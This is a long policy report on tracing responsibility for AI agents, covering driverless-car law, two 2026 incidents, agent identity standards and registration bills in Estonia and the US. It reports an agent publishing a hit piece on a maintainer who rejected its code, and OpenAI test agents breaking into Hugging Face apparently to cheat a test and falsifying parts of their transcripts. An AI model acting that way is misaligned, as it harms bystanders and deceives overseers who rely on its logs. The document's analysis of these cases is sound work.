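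Waymo reasonably replies that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, some passengers who switched to human-driven cars are now less safe. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of how its cars behave around road workers on a freeway. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from earlier driving.

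The DMV's decision is easier to defend because the restriction was narrow. Waymo could keep operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. A regulator that could only revoke permits might have hesitated to do so over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

However, restricting a company does not fix its software. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to restrictions and a recall, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Its cars were in construction zones again by November. This time the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for lifting the restriction.

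### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California in settling who answers for the driving. Before the government authorises a type of car to drive itself, a company must agree to become its authorised self-driving entity. That company will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and it takes on general responsibility for how the car drives.

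Some of these cars will still have a person in the driving seat who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. Suppose Ms Rees turns on her car's self-driving system on the M4 and the car passes a speed camera at 62 mph in a 50 mph zone. She has committed no offence, because the Act gives the user-in-charge immunity for the way the car drives itself. The regulator can instead take the matter up with the authorised company, which may face a penalty or lose its authorisation.

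If the car signals that she must take over and she sleeps through the warning, she loses her immunity and becomes answerable as a driver again once the allowed time runs out. Even while immune, she remains responsible for matters unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car.

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the car and deal with problems such as a breakdown in a live lane. The passengers are no more responsible for the driving than they would be in an ordinary taxi. One company can be both the authorised entity and the operator, which would be the natural arrangement for a firm such as Waymo.

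Victims do not have to work out which of these parties was at fault before they are paid. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer of an automated car pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of the British scheme is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, but it depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced it would bring forward permits for small trials of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The scheme is therefore better evidence of how a legislature can divide responsibility than of whether the division works. California's DMV, by contrast, has already used its powers against a large company.

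### Owners and companies chosen in advance

Under drone law, owners register themselves, and Remote ID adds the operator's location. Under driverless-car law, the responsible party on record is a company that the state approved before the first trip. The difference partly reflects who makes the decisions. A drone pilot usually chooses where to fly and can land at any moment, so it seems fair to look for the pilot first, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses only the destination.

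Hundreds of thousands of hobbyists can afford a $5 drone registration, but few of them could submit a safety case or a bond. Driverless-car regulators can ask for both because they deal with a small number of well-funded companies. Those companies have a lasting reason to cooperate, since losing a permit would cost them far more than any fine.

Some AI agents resemble driverless taxis and others resemble drones. The customer who asked for a cheap flight to Lisbon looks much more like a taxi passenger than a drone pilot. Registering only her name would leave out the companies that decided how the agent behaves. But someone who downloads an open-weight model, changes it and runs it at home is closer to the builder of a home-made drone. No company answers for that agent as Waymo does for its taxis, and a regulator would have nobody to call within 30 seconds.

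## Two AI agent incidents and how the party behind them was found

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and the person who ran it has never given a legal name. In July a large group of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Five days after it announced the intrusion, OpenAI said the agents were its own. No public register listed the agents in either case, so identifying who was responsible depended on the traces the agents left and on what the people behind them chose to admit.

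### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. On 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change to the library on GitHub, where its developers work on the code. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published an 1,100-word post on its own blog attacking him. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

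Shambaugh had little trouble telling that he was dealing with an agent. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, pointed to the crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile. These emoji are a running joke among users of OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. The account name also connected the code, the comments and the blog. The first two links of the identification chain therefore worked better than they usually do for a car, because the mark was public and did not have to be read in the dark.

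But the account name did not lead to a person. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to collect GitHub's data on when the account had been active. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself. He also plotted its activity by time of day, but the plot seemed mostly to show when Americans were online, because the agent spent much of its time replying to other people.

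Several companies probably had more useful records. GitHub would normally have an email address and the network addresses used to access the account. The companies that supplied the agent's AI models would have customer accounts and perhaps payment details. If the operator rented the computer that the agent ran on, the hosting company would have a customer record too.

A victim cannot get these records just by asking. American courts allow people to sue an unnamed defendant and then seek a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, but many judges want to see that the claim has some merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Shambaugh's posts mention no such lawsuit, and a subpoena might have led only to a throwaway email address. Tracing the operator through the model companies would have been harder still, because the operator switched between several of them and none saw everything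 the agent was doing. Each would have had to work out which of its many customers was running MJ Rathbun.

### An anonymous confession

Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name.

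Six days after the attack, someone came forward with an explanation on the agent's blog. They also shared the file that set out the agent's personality, most of which matched a copy the agent had posted. This is good evidence that the person was the operator, or at least had access to the agent's accounts. They called the project a social experiment and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. They said they gave the agent very short instructions, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

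Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He cannot be much more certain, because outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub. A claimant who knew the operator's name would still need the private logs to show whether the operator had been malicious or merely careless.

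The operator did not give a legal name. Shambaugh found some clues to their location and background but withheld them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A commenter on the forum Hacker News mentioned an amateur investigation that may have identified the operator, but did not link to it. That comment is too weak as evidence to count as an identification.

Shambaugh therefore had no record in which to look up the person behind the account. The operator decided how much to confess and when, and could have said nothing. A verified credential might have connected the account to a checked name, but nothing required the operator to use one. The agent kept running for those six days and stopped being active on GitHub only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

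In a second incident that week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. AI had produced false or damaging text about Shambaugh in both incidents, but only in the second was a known publisher responsible for it.

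### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents in these tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

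Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a capable victim working alone could tell that agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but not which model powered them. The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It thought the agents might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

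The main dates below come from that disclosure, OpenAI's public statement (2026) and its updates, and the longer technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it without knowing who was responsible |
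| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents in its own systems, with no sign yet of a connection |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
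| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The date of OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts it on 16 July. Whatever the date, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a worried customer, apparently unaware that its own agents were the intruders.

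### How the evidence matched

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, partly by accident. OpenAI's staff were looking through files that the agents had stored on an outside service when they found login credentials for Hugging Face, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigation had shown that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

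The storage account could have misled an investigator with no other evidence. It belonged to an uninvolved user of the outside service, so tracing it would have led to an innocent person, as tracing a copied number plate does. The server name was a much better clue. Hugging Face or the police might eventually have traced it to OpenAI without help, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had recognised it before the two companies spoke.

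OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. It deserves credit for that, but its choice was not entirely free. Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI and had gone to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been very risky. MJ Rathbun's operator faced no comparable pressure.

Every step in the identification eventually worked, though not as it does for a car. The agents carried no official mark, but they left traces that pointed to OpenAI, and Hugging Face had kept them. OpenAI's internal records then supplied the information that a registry would supply for a license plate. Identification was also easier because OpenAI was the agents' developer, provider, deployer and user.

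The slowest part was OpenAI's discovery of what its agents had done. Its monitoring had flagged unusual agent activity on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and again on 5 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If Hugging Face had known to telephone OpenAI on 14 July, the person who answered might honestly have said that OpenAI was not involved. A compulsory register would not have solved this, since a listed contact can only pass on what the company knows.

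The owners of four other services depended even more on OpenAI. The agents had used an account on each service, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners itself. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) describes how Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that the agents had not compromised the cloud company Modal, only an application that a Modal customer was running there.

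METR's report provides some outside confirmation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and, mostly with the help of AI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts show OpenAI's agents joining the attack. But METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence for the dates of its discovery. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says any important cuts are noted in the report.

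METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The changes were small and did not prevent anyone from identifying OpenAI. Still, investigators rely on logs in place of witnesses, and a log that an agent can alter is much weaker evidence in court. A rule requiring companies to keep such logs would also need to require a copy that the agents could not access.

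### What officials did with a name

Once OpenAI had identified itself, state officials knew where to send their demands. A group of 15 states asked it for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena in August. California served one on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. The state wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the return of any profits from the alleged violations. These remedies would mostly benefit the public, not Hugging Face. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC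 as defendants because it must name legal entities, and "OpenAI" is only what people call them.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The dispute has moved from whose agents they were to whether OpenAI was at fault. Nobody can take up the question of fault with MJ Rathbun's operator until someone finds the operator.

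Identifying the party behind an AI agent does not guarantee that party's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted documents. No court has yet tested these allegations. But California can at least ask a judge to compel better answers, because it knows who has them.

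### How common unidentified agents are

Two cases cannot show how often agents cause harm without anyone finding the person responsible. Both victims were unusually well placed to notice what was happening. Shambaugh had experimented with similar agents and could spend hours that day writing a reply, and Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team. A café owner who receives forty hostile reviews may never suspect an agent, particularly if each review appears under an ordinary human name.

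The closest thing to a count comes from California's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In all of these incidents, OpenAI knew or later worked out that the agents were its own, so the figures are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how often nobody can identify an agent's operator.

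Counting accounts that look like agents would not work well either. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as agents produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. He is unsure whether that figure includes people who told their agents what to post.

Hit-and-run figures exist because police record a crash even when they never find the driver. There seems to be no equivalent list of cases where an agent caused harm and its operator remained unknown, so nobody can yet calculate what share of harmful agent incidents end as Shambaugh's did.

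## How technical agent identity systems differ from a legal register

The AI agent MJ Rathbun had a valid GitHub login when it attacked Scott Shambaugh. GitHub could tell the agent's account from every other account, but Shambaugh still had nobody to sue. Most technical work on agent identity deals with how services like GitHub decide whether to let an agent in and what to let it do. A legal register is meant to give people in Shambaugh's position the name and address of whoever answers for the agent.

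### One purchase by an agent

Suppose Ms Novak wants an AI agent to buy her a flight to Lisbon. She could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to spend no more than £150. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) advise against this because the agent may do something unexpected or an attacker may trick it. They propose a safer procedure that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons.

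Novak first logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for its users to other sites. This step, called authentication, confirms who she is. The provider then issues a token, a small signed file containing information about her. She also registers the agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent. Her software could register the agent automatically when she sets it up.

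Novak then signs a third token, which allows the agent to buy one economy ticket to Lisbon by Friday for at most £150. This token delegates a limited part of her authority to the agent, in a form that other people can check. It refers to the other two tokens, so it ties her to this particular agent. It also has an expiry date, and she can cancel it.

The agent presents its tokens to a booking site that already has Novak's card on file. The site checks the signatures and compares the purchase with her limits. This comparison is an example of authorisation, which means deciding what an identified person or agent may do. Her limits allow a £140 economy ticket but not a £900 business-class seat. The site then logs which agent bought the ticket, on whose authority and at what price. If Novak later says she never asked for it, she and the site can examine the record.

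The log is less useful to a stranger. South and colleagues want a cryptographic link between the delegation and the user's digital identity, but would accept an email account as that identity. The airline learns Novak's legal name anyway, because it needs a passenger's name for the ticket. If she had sent the agent to open a free account on a discussion forum, the forum's operator might learn only the email address of whoever authorised it.

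Many people skip the procedure. In *Back to the Future*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops technical standards, complains that users commonly give agents their own passwords. The booking site then sees only Novak's account, and its log cannot show whether she or the agent bought the ticket. Companies often give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that give any program that presents them access to a service. These keys do not prove identity, since anyone who copies one can use it.

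NIST prefers credentials that expire quickly and work only for the agent that holds a matching secret. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, but someone harmed by an agent may not discover the harm until months after its credential has expired. The issuer would therefore have to keep a record of the recipient for much longer than the credential lasts.

Asking Novak to approve every step would not necessarily produce better evidence. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A log entry showing that she approved a purchase would then be weak evidence that she knew what she was buying.

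### An identifier for each running agent

South and colleagues built on *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes assigning a number to each "instance", roughly one user's session with one AI system. Two people talking to the same version of Claude would be using two instances. Asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer would create another, so a popular service might need an enormous number of IDs.

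Each ID has two parts. One is an identifier, a unique string of characters that works like an aircraft's tail number. The other is a set of attributes, such as the company running the system, the system's safety test results, or its past incidents.

An agent's ID could also record which agent created it. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it creates a separate agent for each person it wants to persuade. An investigator who caught one of these agents could follow the links back to the one that took the user's instructions. In the invented case set in 2030, an assistant made seventeen copies of itself, and the FBI had no such links to follow.

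Chan and colleagues also considered how attackers might misuse IDs. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, or make one up and attribute it to a trusted company. Encryption and digital signatures protect fairly well against both. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, much as a thief puts a copied number plate on another car. To prevent this, the system must bind the ID to what the agent sends.

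In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with agent IDs. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, though a payment service might limit how many requests those agents could make. An ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes were high, and perhaps only government authorities would see it. An ID could therefore distinguish one agent from millions of others without naming anyone who uses it.

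*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to the link to a person. It uses the term "identity binding" for confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper itself compares this to licence plates and vehicle registries. It notes that some online services can attribute an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous account, and that an OAuth token works for one service, so the token cannot show that the same agent was active on two.

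Binding an identity does not require publishing it. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them when someone needed to take legal action, as internet providers release customers' details to criminal investigators. Chan and colleagues still have concerns about this arrangement, because the names might leak and whistleblowers have good reasons to stay anonymous. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

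### Signed requests

Websites have a more immediate reason to recognise agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was not human, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). A bot traditionally gives its name in a line of text at the start of each request, and anyone can copy that line.

A signed request is harder to fake. The company running the agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key at its web address. The agent uses the private key to sign details of each request, such as the site it is visiting and the time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the general method in 2024 and then began work on a version for bots and agents, called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's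 ChatGPT agent was an early user of signed requests.

A shop that receives abusive signed requests can tell which company's agent sent them, which is much better than relying on a name the agent supplies. It still doesn't know which of the company's customers was using the agent. The signature proves only control of a key and a web address, so a well-known company is easy to trace, but the signature may not reveal who is responsible if a fraudster set up the address last week.

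### Unfinished standards

These systems work best with one user, one agent and one site. Novak's agent might instead use a price-comparison agent, which uses a third agent to search the airline's website. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no production-ready standard that would let every site along such a chain trace the authority back to Novak. The IETF has an early draft on the subject.

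NIST is planning a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's approval so that the human cannot later deny having given it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November, reported that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and still described the project as planned.

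The project will begin with agents that organisations run on their own systems and leave agents from untrusted outsiders for later. This is a reasonable place to start because a company can control its own agents, but Shambaugh and Hugging Face had to deal with agents run by someone else. The standards in the proposed US Stop Rogue AI Act similarly focus on finding agents inside organisations' networks.

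NIST says that agents working for ordinary consumers are harder to identify because the businesses they visit have little control over them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but this work is also at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is still maturing.

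Some of this work could eventually link agents to legal names. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies building ways to verify agents. GLEIF oversees the 20-character codes that identify companies in financial markets. Unlike an email address, a credential tied to one of these codes would identify a legal entity.

### Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers

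A proposal from August 2026 comes closest to combining a credential with a number plate. It grew out of a two-day workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held for 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Hadfield and colleagues describe it in AI Frontiers, an online publication that the center funds.

An agent would have to register with a third-party registry and name a principal, the person or company responsible for it. The registry would then issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means that the identifier does not reveal the principal's name. The article does not explain "pairwise", but in existing login standards it means that each site receives a different identifier for the same user. Novak's agent would have one identifier at the airline and another at her hotel, so the two businesses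 could not use the identifiers to combine their records about her. Only the registry could connect both identifiers to Novak.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent with four main kinds of information:

- an "agent bill of materials", listing the AI models inside the agent, the evaluations they have been through and the company that provides the agent
- the identity of the principal
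- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- anything else a particular industry needs, such as the agent's purpose

A business dealing with the agent could choose how much to check. A newspaper's website might ignore identity. A shop might confirm only that the identifier exists, while a bank facing a large transfer might ask who the principal is and whether they authorised the transfer.

To protect privacy, a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information in escrow and disclose all or part of it only if the agent had caused harm, and only in response to "due process of law". Hadfield and colleagues say the system needs no new legislation or government body, because companies could build it from existing and proposed standards. The agent code that Estonia is considering differs in this respect.

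Like a credential, the identifier is optional for users, and sites can check it automatically. Like a number plate, it means little by itself but can be traced to a legal person through somebody else's records. Unlike a number plate, it differs from site to site. Two witnesses to an accident can compare the plates they saw to establish that they saw the same car. If one agent cheated both an airline and a hotel, the two businesses would hold different identifiers and would need the registry's help to discover that the same culprit was responsible.

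The article also leaves unclear what a victim would have to do to get a name. It says at one point that people could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", and at another that disclosure from escrow would follow due process. For someone who has lost £300, getting a court order would be a much heavier burden than filling in a request form. A bystander would also never have received an identifier. If MJ Rathbun had shown one to GitHub, Shambaugh would have had to get it from GitHub before he could approach the registry.

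Much would depend on how carefully a private registry checked the names it was given. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A registry that earned a fee for each agent would face a similar temptation to accept whatever name a customer typed in. The drone register shows that a government can be just as lax, though giving a government a false name carries a larger legal risk.

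### Credentials and registers compared

The table sets an ordinary agent credential and the proposed pairwise identifier beside vehicle registration in Massachusetts.

| | Agent credential | Pairwise identifier (proposed) | Vehicle register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No, though a site may insist on one | No, though a site may insist on one | Yes, for cars on public roads |
| What does it prove? | Control of a key or account, and sometimes permission for a task | That the agent has a registered principal | That the state issued this plate for this car and recorded an owner |
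| Does anyone check a legal name? | Sometimes; an email address may be enough | The registry links the agent to a legal person, but the proposal sets no method of checking | Usually, against ownership papers |
| Who can unmask the person? | The company that holds the account, often only under a subpoena | The registry or escrow holder, after due process | Police and courts, and lawyers or insurers with a permitted reason |
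| Does a presumption or an address for court papers follow? | No | No presumption; disclosure might supply an address | Both |
| What is the penalty for going without? | The site may refuse or slow down the agent | The site may refuse the agent | A fine, and police can stop the car |

A technical identity system can prove which agent acted without identifying a person who answers for it. Suppose an agent posts forty false reviews of a café. The review site requires credentials and can prove that all forty came from the same agent, acting with its user's permission, but the credential leads to an email account that somebody opened under a false name. The site can block the agent, but without a legal register that names a responsible person, the café owner cannot tell whom to sue.

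Stronger authentication would only partly solve this. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key does not guarantee who is operating an agent or that its code is unchanged, and proposes adding biometric checks and a cryptographic proof of which code ran. A fingerprint check could show that the same person authorised all forty reviews, but the café owner's lawyer would still need that person's name and address.

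Suppose a state requires companies to register the agents they run, and a travel company complies. One of its booking agents guesses a password and gets into an airline's staff system without showing any credential of its own. The airline's logs contain the address of a server that the travel company uses, and the register supplies the company's legal name and an address for court papers. The airline needed the server log to use the register, just as police need somebody to read a plate before they can look up the car's owner.

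California could likewise sue OpenAI's two legal entities, whose names were already in public company records, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed no credential identifying OpenAI.

### Engineering before new law

Some scholars think legislators should let engineers act first. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), by a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, treats agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, as a list of problems for software designers to prevent. Desai and Riedl think it a mistake to apply those rules directly to software.

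Their main tool is the API, the interface through which one program requests actions from another. A human assistant who overspends may commit the employer to the purchase and face the consequences later, whereas a booking site's API can reject an over-budget £900 ticket before anyone pays. Desai and Riedl consider such controls "arguably stronger than" the law's ways of disciplining a human agent.

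They also rely on training models to refuse harmful requests. One of their examples is a request for 200,000 social media posts falsely accusing Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi of working for foreign powers. They would extend this training to cover loyalty, so that an agent acts in its user's interest and avoids conflicts of interest, as the law requires of human agents. Finally, they want agents to explain themselves well enough for users to prevent or reverse mistakes.

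This argument is persuasive for shopping. Novak would much rather have the site reject an expensive ticket than win a lawsuit about it, and the site can do that without a register. Rejection also takes only milliseconds, which matters when an agent can make hundreds of purchases before its user looks at the screen.

Private systems do not bind third parties. An API controls what happens on one service, and terms of use apply only to people who agreed to them. Shambaugh had no agreement with MJ Rathbun's operator. Matplotlib could reject the agent's code, but its rules could not stop the agent from publishing a post about him. Somebody who wants 200,000 false posts can look for a model that will write them. If the controls fail, the injured person needs someone to sue, and no private standard can force an operator who has not agreed to it to give their name.

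Desai and Riedl argue that existing legal rules, together with better engineering, can deal with AI agents. But a victim can use those rules only after finding someone to apply them to, and an API at a booking site does not help with that.

Private standards can spread widely without a statute. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, became normal without any central authority enforcing it, because browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it. If the largest platforms refused agents without identifiers, anonymous agents could operate in far fewer places, which is perhaps the strongest argument for starting with voluntary systems. However, a valid HTTPS certificate can mean little to a victim, because a website that steals card numbers can have one too.

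## Bills to register AI agents in Estonia and the United States

A statute, unlike a private standard, could make it an offence for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator to withhold their name. Two bills that have not become law, one in Estonia and one in the United States, would each create an official register of AI agents, but neither would create such an offence. The Estonian register would record the person an agent works for, and the American one would record whoever provides the agent.

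### Estonia's "AI ID codes"

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to create digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes a scheme for people, companies and organisations in which owners could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed amount. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and "who is ultimately responsible".

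Estonia wants to extend to software the system through which Estonians already act for one another, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government who was giving a personal view, says the country is not now trying to give agents rights or legal personhood. Some people took the plan for a much bigger change. Bloomberg's headline announced that Estonia would grant AI bots legal rights, and a former Estonian minister wrote of the world's first official non-human member of society. Ilves says nearly all of this coverage missed the point.

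### How Estonians already act for each other

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. The tax board, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under that number, so records about the same person can be matched. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger can't use it without the owner's identity card or phone and the passcodes.

Because everyone has a code, one person can act for another without borrowing a password. An accountant can file a company's tax return under her own login once the company has given her that right in the tax board's system. Each permission records who gave it, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Permissions can be narrow. Ilves counts more than 190 that he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

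An AI agent cannot receive such a permission because it has no code. For example, an agent that prepares a tax return for Mr Tamm, a landlord in Tartu, has to log in as him. If it leaves out the rent from one of his flats, the omission appears in the log as his own. If the agent had a separate code, the log would show that a machine prepared the return for Tamm.

According to Ilves, the design under discussion in August would give each person one extra code, in the same format as the personal code but probably beginning with a 9. The state would keep these codes in a separate register. Any number of agents could use the same code. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another Estonian technologist, who pointed out that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day.

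This approach settles what to register without anyone having to count models or copies. If Tamm's agent made seventeen copies of itself, they would all carry the same code. Tamm might have trouble working out which copy had missed a rent payment, but that would matter less to the tax board, because the code on every copy would lead to him.

### The October draft and its critics

Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, says that the initial plan let both individuals and companies register several agents each. Under the October draft, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how the system worked before going further. The code would link to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

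Canada's experience with its long-gun register suggests that starting small is sensible. But a register that excludes companies leaves out many of the agents that strangers are likely to meet, such as a travel company's booking agent. The limit of one agent also fits badly with the dozens of agents Kotka describes, unless people can move the code from one agent to another.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said that the government had not prepared it properly, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian identity card. Giving broad powers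 to agents with weaker protection could lower the security of the whole system.

Ansper's objection follows from how the personal code works. The code can safely appear on an invoice because a person also needs the identity card to prove that the code is theirs. Without an equally secure check, a stranger could copy Tamm's agent code as easily as a number plate, and the official register would then identify the stranger's agent as Tamm's.

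The State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline, and no ministry approved it in that time.

The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear of a non-human member of society, but not Cybernetica's main worry, which was security. Vahtras also argued that agents need state regulation because people hand over their credit card details when an agent books a flight. A code alone would not change this, because a foreign airline would still ask for the card number.

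Despite Cybernetica's criticism, the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI*. The bill would let people register an agent code, so registration appears to be voluntary. The approval came less than three weeks after the criticism was reported, which left little time to design a new way for agents to authenticate themselves. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must pass the bill before it becomes law.

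The Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The critics seem too harsh about the code's use inside Estonia, where it could let a tax board or bank tell Tamm from his software for the first time. Their criticism is stronger if the government presents the code as protection against harmful agents, because someone planning harm has no reason to register an agent.

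Even an honest user's code can show only whose agent it was, in this case Tamm's. As Teige observes, it is harder to establish who authorised the action. Tamm may have told the agent to leave out the rent, or the agent may have misread a spreadsheet. To find out which, the tax board would need the permission he gave the agent and a record of his instructions.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor of the bill, numbered S. 5051. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is still pending, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. On the day of the introduction, OpenAI admitted that its agents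 had broken into Hugging Face, and Warner cited the break-in when he presented the bill.

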